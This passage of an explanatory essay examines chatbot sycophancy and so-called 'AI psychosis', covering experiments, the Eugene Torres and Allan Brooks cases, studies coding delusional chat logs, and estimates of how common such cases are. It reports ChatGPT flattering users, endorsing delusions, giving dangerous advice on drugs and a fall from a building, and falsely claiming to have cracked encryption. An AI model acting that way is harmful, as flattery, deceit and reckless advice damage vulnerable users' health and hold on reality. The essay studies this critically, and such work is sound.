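The participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, on problems that had little lasting importance to most of them. Few people would see a question about training two horses as part of their identity. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is involved, such as in politics or conflict.

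The conversations were also brief, at about nine messages counting both sides. Each task started a new conversation, so a flattering chatbot couldn't return to the same belief day after day. People who use AI at least weekly showed more moderation than those who use it less (0.26 standard deviations against 0.10), which suggests that familiarity doesn't make people easier to polarize. But weekly use is very different from spending hours a day on one idea.

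A bonus payment may have made the conversations more useful than usual. Participants whose messages ranked in the top half for being "engaged and on-topic" earned an extra 25 cents. The bonus gave participants a reason to ask questions, which can draw out facts that a user looking only for approval would never hear. Both chat groups had this incentive, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it could have increased the moderation relative to no chat.

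Finally, an average over thousands of decisions is a very poor measure of rare, severe harm. Suppose one in a thousand conversations with the ordinary chatbot, or about five in total, had gone badly wrong and pushed the person three standard deviations further in the direction they already leaned. The gap between the two groups would have changed by less than 0.01, and the result would still have been a moderation of about 0.2.

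## Chat records and cases of delusion

Researchers cannot ethically try to make people delusional, so the evidence on the most severe harm comes from individual cases, donated chat logs and companies' own estimates. Journalists often call this harm "AI psychosis". Batista and Griffiths use the more cautious term "delusion-like epistemic states" for beliefs "markedly divergent from reality". This differs from the psychiatric definition of a delusion.

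### What clinicians mean by a delusion

The DSM-5, the main diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. This resistance to evidence matters more than how strange the belief is. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, point out that mistaken beliefs are common and that mentally healthy people often have paranoid or supernatural ideas. An explanation of delusions therefore needs to show why some people never give up such beliefs.

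By this test, the user in the Princeton proof isn't deluded, even when she is 99 percent sure of something false. She would change her mind if her examples started to come from the world instead of from her own guess. In the movie case, five fair examples at the average rate would bring her confidence in the false belief from 99 percent back to 60 percent, and five more would make her about 98 percent sure of the truth.

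Real delusions do not always fit the definition. Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2006), in *Explaining delusions*, found exceptions to every part of the manual's earlier wording. For example, a man with a delusion that his wife is unfaithful may be right, and about half of patients with delusions accept that they could be mistaken. Roughly 10 percent of the general population score higher on questionnaires about delusional ideas than the average psychotic inpatient, and many of these people are not disabled by their beliefs. Bell and colleagues conclude that a good theory must also explain why some odd beliefs cause distress and disability while others do no harm.

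Batista and Griffiths cite this review in a footnote, where they call their mechanism "consistent with cognitive models of delusion". The closest model is Freeman and Garety's account of persecutory delusions. In that account, a delusion persists because it brings relief by explaining a strange experience, because the person collects evidence for it and avoids or discounts evidence against it, and because distress continues. Only the biased handling of evidence resembles the Princeton mechanism, and Freeman and Garety attribute that bias to the patient, not to the source of the evidence.

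Lincoln and colleagues found 74 published models that address why delusions last. Selectively searching for support is one of many proposed causes. Most of the models emphasize reward and avoidance. In these models, the belief brings relief or protects the person's self-esteem, or the person avoids situations that would correct it. A chatbot could reinforce a delusion this way without supplying any evidence, by telling someone with low self-esteem that they are a genius.

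### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York, used ChatGPT for office tasks before he began discussing with it whether reality is a simulation. He had no history of mental illness, according to Chandra and colleagues, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, which does not name him, dates the episode to May. It reports that he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-story building if he believed it completely, and that ChatGPT assured him he would not fall.

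In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video with his eight-year-old son. He spent 300 hours talking with it over the next 21 days and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. The New York Times analyzed the full transcript in an article that also ran in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

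Some of what ChatGPT told Brooks fits the Princeton account of selected truths. When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. It left out the far larger number of people without degrees whose theories failed. But ChatGPT also made things up, claiming that it had cracked industry-standard encryption in a simulation and could keep working while he slept. Brooks did not have the expertise to recognize these hallucinations, so his case cannot show that selected truths alone would have convinced him.

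ChatGPT also explained away the best evidence against the theory. Brooks wrote to security experts and government agencies, and almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious.

Both men continued even though they suspected flattery. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. These reassurances were weak evidence because they all came from the source he was trying to check. He finally described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. He then confronted ChatGPT until it said that the discoveries were not real.

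Experts disagree about whether Brooks was clinically delusional. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist Brooks began seeing two months later did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks gave up his belief once he received a credible outside opinion, which counts against calling it fixed. He is now suing OpenAI (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*), and the court may have to consider the same question.

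### How the cases came to light

Brooks helped found the Human Line Project, a support group that has also become the best-known source of cases. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how another founder, the Canadian business coach Etienne Brisson, began collecting them. One of Brisson's relatives had been involuntarily hospitalized for three weeks after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and invited people to fill in an online form. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people. About ten replied, and six of them described a death or a hospitalization.

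The project had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. They add that serious cases of delusional spiraling have been linked to at least 14 deaths. The support group has about 200 members, including relatives of those affected.

This way of collecting cases is good at finding severe ones, but it can't show how common they are. It also misses people who still believe what the chatbot told them. One member, James, spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, and realized what had happened to him only when he read about Brooks in the newspaper.

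### What 19 chat logs contain

Chat logs record what each side wrote during such an episode, which people may not remember reliably. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people. Some had answered a public call for volunteers who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and others gave their logs through the Human Line Project. Several had already told their stories to the media, and one had died by suicide. Where the chatbot was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

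The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing romantic interest or dismissing counterevidence. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read each message, along with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A score of at least seven usually counted as a match, but codes about harm required at least nine.

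To check this, the researchers coded 560 messages by hand. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini's agreement with the human majority was 0.57, slightly below the human coders' agreement with one another (0.61). Some codes were much less reliable. Gemini marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82.

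The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of messages. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages.

Averaged across the 19 people, more than 70 percent of chatbot messages showed at least one of six signs of sycophancy. One of those signs, found in 36.3 percent of messages, is a "reflective summary", in which the chatbot restates what the user has said to show that it has understood. Good therapists do this too, so the overall figure is less alarming than it sounds. The figure for grand significance is more telling. In about a third of replies, the chatbot told users that their ideas would change the world, which few people hear so often.

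The study had no comparison group, so it is not yet known how unusual the logs are. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions and did not code conversations from heavy chatbot users who stay well. If chatbots praise those users just as lavishly, praise alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm.

The codes also do not capture selective confirmation as Batista and Griffiths define it. They record praise, agreement and dismissal of counterevidence, but not whether the chatbot's supporting examples were true or what it left out. Researchers could check the logs for both, at least for claims about established mathematics and physics. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, so many could be checked this way.

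Conversations tended to continue for longer after messages in which the chatbot ascribed grand significance and after messages expressing romantic interest. Flattery may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to flatter them more.

### The chatbot's influence on itself

Mehta and colleagues tried to work out who was influencing whom. They used a language model to mark whether each message endorsed a delusion, then measured how well earlier messages predicted later ones. They appear to have used nearly the same logs as the coding study, so their results are not independent of it.

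In their statistical model, every delusional message adds to a running total, which fades with each turn. For the user's next message, the model is roughly

log-odds of a delusion = baseline + β₁ × (chatbot's earlier delusions, faded) + β₂ × (user's earlier delusions, faded)

where β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly each total affects the user. A second equation does the same for the chatbot's next message. Together they describe four kinds of influence, each with its own strength and its own half-life, which is the number of turns it takes to fade by half.

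| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but more than three-quarters of that effect is gone after one turn. The chatbot's own messages affect its later ones less at first, but this effect fades slowly, so it builds up as the chatbot sends more messages. On average, the accumulated effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion.

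The chatbot's influence on itself and the user's influence on themselves have similar strengths and half-lives. The chatbot's average effect is almost three times as large, mainly because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages and the users in only 15.3 percent. The result therefore depends on how much delusional text the chatbots wrote as well as on how consistent they were with themselves.

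A chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones because it processes the whole conversation each time it responds. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, compared chatbots to improvisational actors who keep adding to a scene. The New York Times tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation. Both continued it much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had rejected the theory when Brooks presented it in a fresh chat. This is a single case, and the prompts were different, but it suggests that the earlier messages mattered more than which chatbot was used.

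If that is right, training a chatbot to agree less with users would solve only part of the problem, because it might still go along with its own earlier mistakes. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. Developers usually test only whether it avoids endorsing one.

However, "influence" is a stronger word than the method can support. The researchers tested whether one side's messages help to predict the other's, beyond what the other side's own history predicts, but messages can predict others without causing them. If a conversation stays on a delusional subject for an hour, both sides will produce delusional messages throughout, and the effect of the shared subject may appear as influence in the model's results.

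The labeling could also exaggerate how long influence lasts. The language model labeled each message with the three previous messages as context, so a delusional passage may have made it more likely to label the next message delusional too. Human coders could test this by labeling each message on its own, though some messages would be hard to interpret without context.

### How common are these cases?

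OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of mania or psychosis. That is about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time. Michigan Public notes that the reporters could not verify the estimate.

That number is nearly 2,000 times the Human Line Project's count because it includes anyone whose messages suggest mania or psychosis, whatever the cause, while the project counts only people who blame a chatbot and have found a way to report it. Many of the people in the larger count would have been ill without ChatGPT. The number of people whom chatbots have made ill is very uncertain.

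Psychiatric records avoid some of these problems because patients don't have to volunteer their stories to a researcher. According to Moore and colleagues, a team led by Olsen reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. To calculate a rate, the researchers would need to know how many of the patients used chatbots. The notes may not show this reliably, since a psychiatrist may never ask about chatbots or may mention them only when something has gone wrong.

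### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that these cases are not a new disorder. They first object that people use the label "AI psychosis" for very different things, from worsening schizophrenia to falling in love with a chatbot. One published definition is so broad that it would cover someone with an anxiety disorder who sleeps badly after using a chatbot. Patients with different disorders may need different treatment, even if they all talk about AI.

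Delusions about technology are also old. An account published in 1810 described James Tilly Matthews, who believed a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Patients have since had delusions about whatever technology was around them, but the types of delusion, such as persecution or a divine mission, have stayed much the same. On this view, a chatbot may supply the subject of a delusion without causing it.

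This is a good argument against a new diagnosis, but it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. The air loom never answered Matthews or told him he was right. Nielsen and Osler accept that this difference matters. They suggest that constant affirmation may lead to what they call "existential drift", in which people gradually lose touch with the world they share with others while the chatbot makes them feel they are still part of it.

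They also doubt that chatbots often cause psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable. They argue that, with so many users, we might expect far more clinical cases if chatbots could do this. That makes a large risk unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. If chatbots triggered psychosis in one user in 100,000, there would be 8,000 cases among 800 million people, and doctors spread across dozens of countries could easily miss the pattern.

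A person's prior vulnerability does not settle whether a chatbot contributed to their delusion. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk for hours and find a chatbot hard to stop using, so the long conversations may be a symptom. But a chatbot that keeps an excited person awake with talk of a world-changing discovery could also make the mania worse. Nielsen and Osler themselves note that substance-induced psychosis seems to require a predisposition as well as the drug, but doctors still treat the drug as part of the cause.

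Drugs complicate both of the best-known cases. Torres was taking ketamine, and Brooks increased his use of cannabis as the conversation became more stressful. Vasan considered the cannabis significant because it can cause psychosis. Brooks disagrees, saying he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. He was also skipping meals and sleeping too little. Some of his friends had come to believe in the discovery too, so the chatbot was not his only source of encouragement.

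### What would count as evidence of cause

Even a complete transcript cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed. Mehta and colleagues mention that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work in therapy, so a blunter chatbot might have made no difference or driven the person away. Brooks did change his mind when Gemini contradicted ChatGPT, but by then weeks of silence from the experts had puzzled him. The number game showed that counterexamples quickly lower people's confidence, but people give up a guess about even numbers much more easily than a belief that they have been chosen to save the world.

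Comparing the weeks before and after a change to a chatbot may be a fairer test than comparing heavy and light users, because users don't choose the change. In February 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to recall earlier conversations, and the New York Times noticed that reports of delusional chats seemed to increase around that time. In April, the company released an unusually flattering update and withdrew it within days. Both changes affected millions of people.

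OpenAI could use the same method to count the conversations with signs of delusion in each of those weeks. Moore and colleagues have asked companies to share anonymized data on harm with independent researchers, who could then check such a count. Reports to journalists and support groups are a poor substitute because each widely read story prompts more people to come forward, as Brooks's story prompted James to do.
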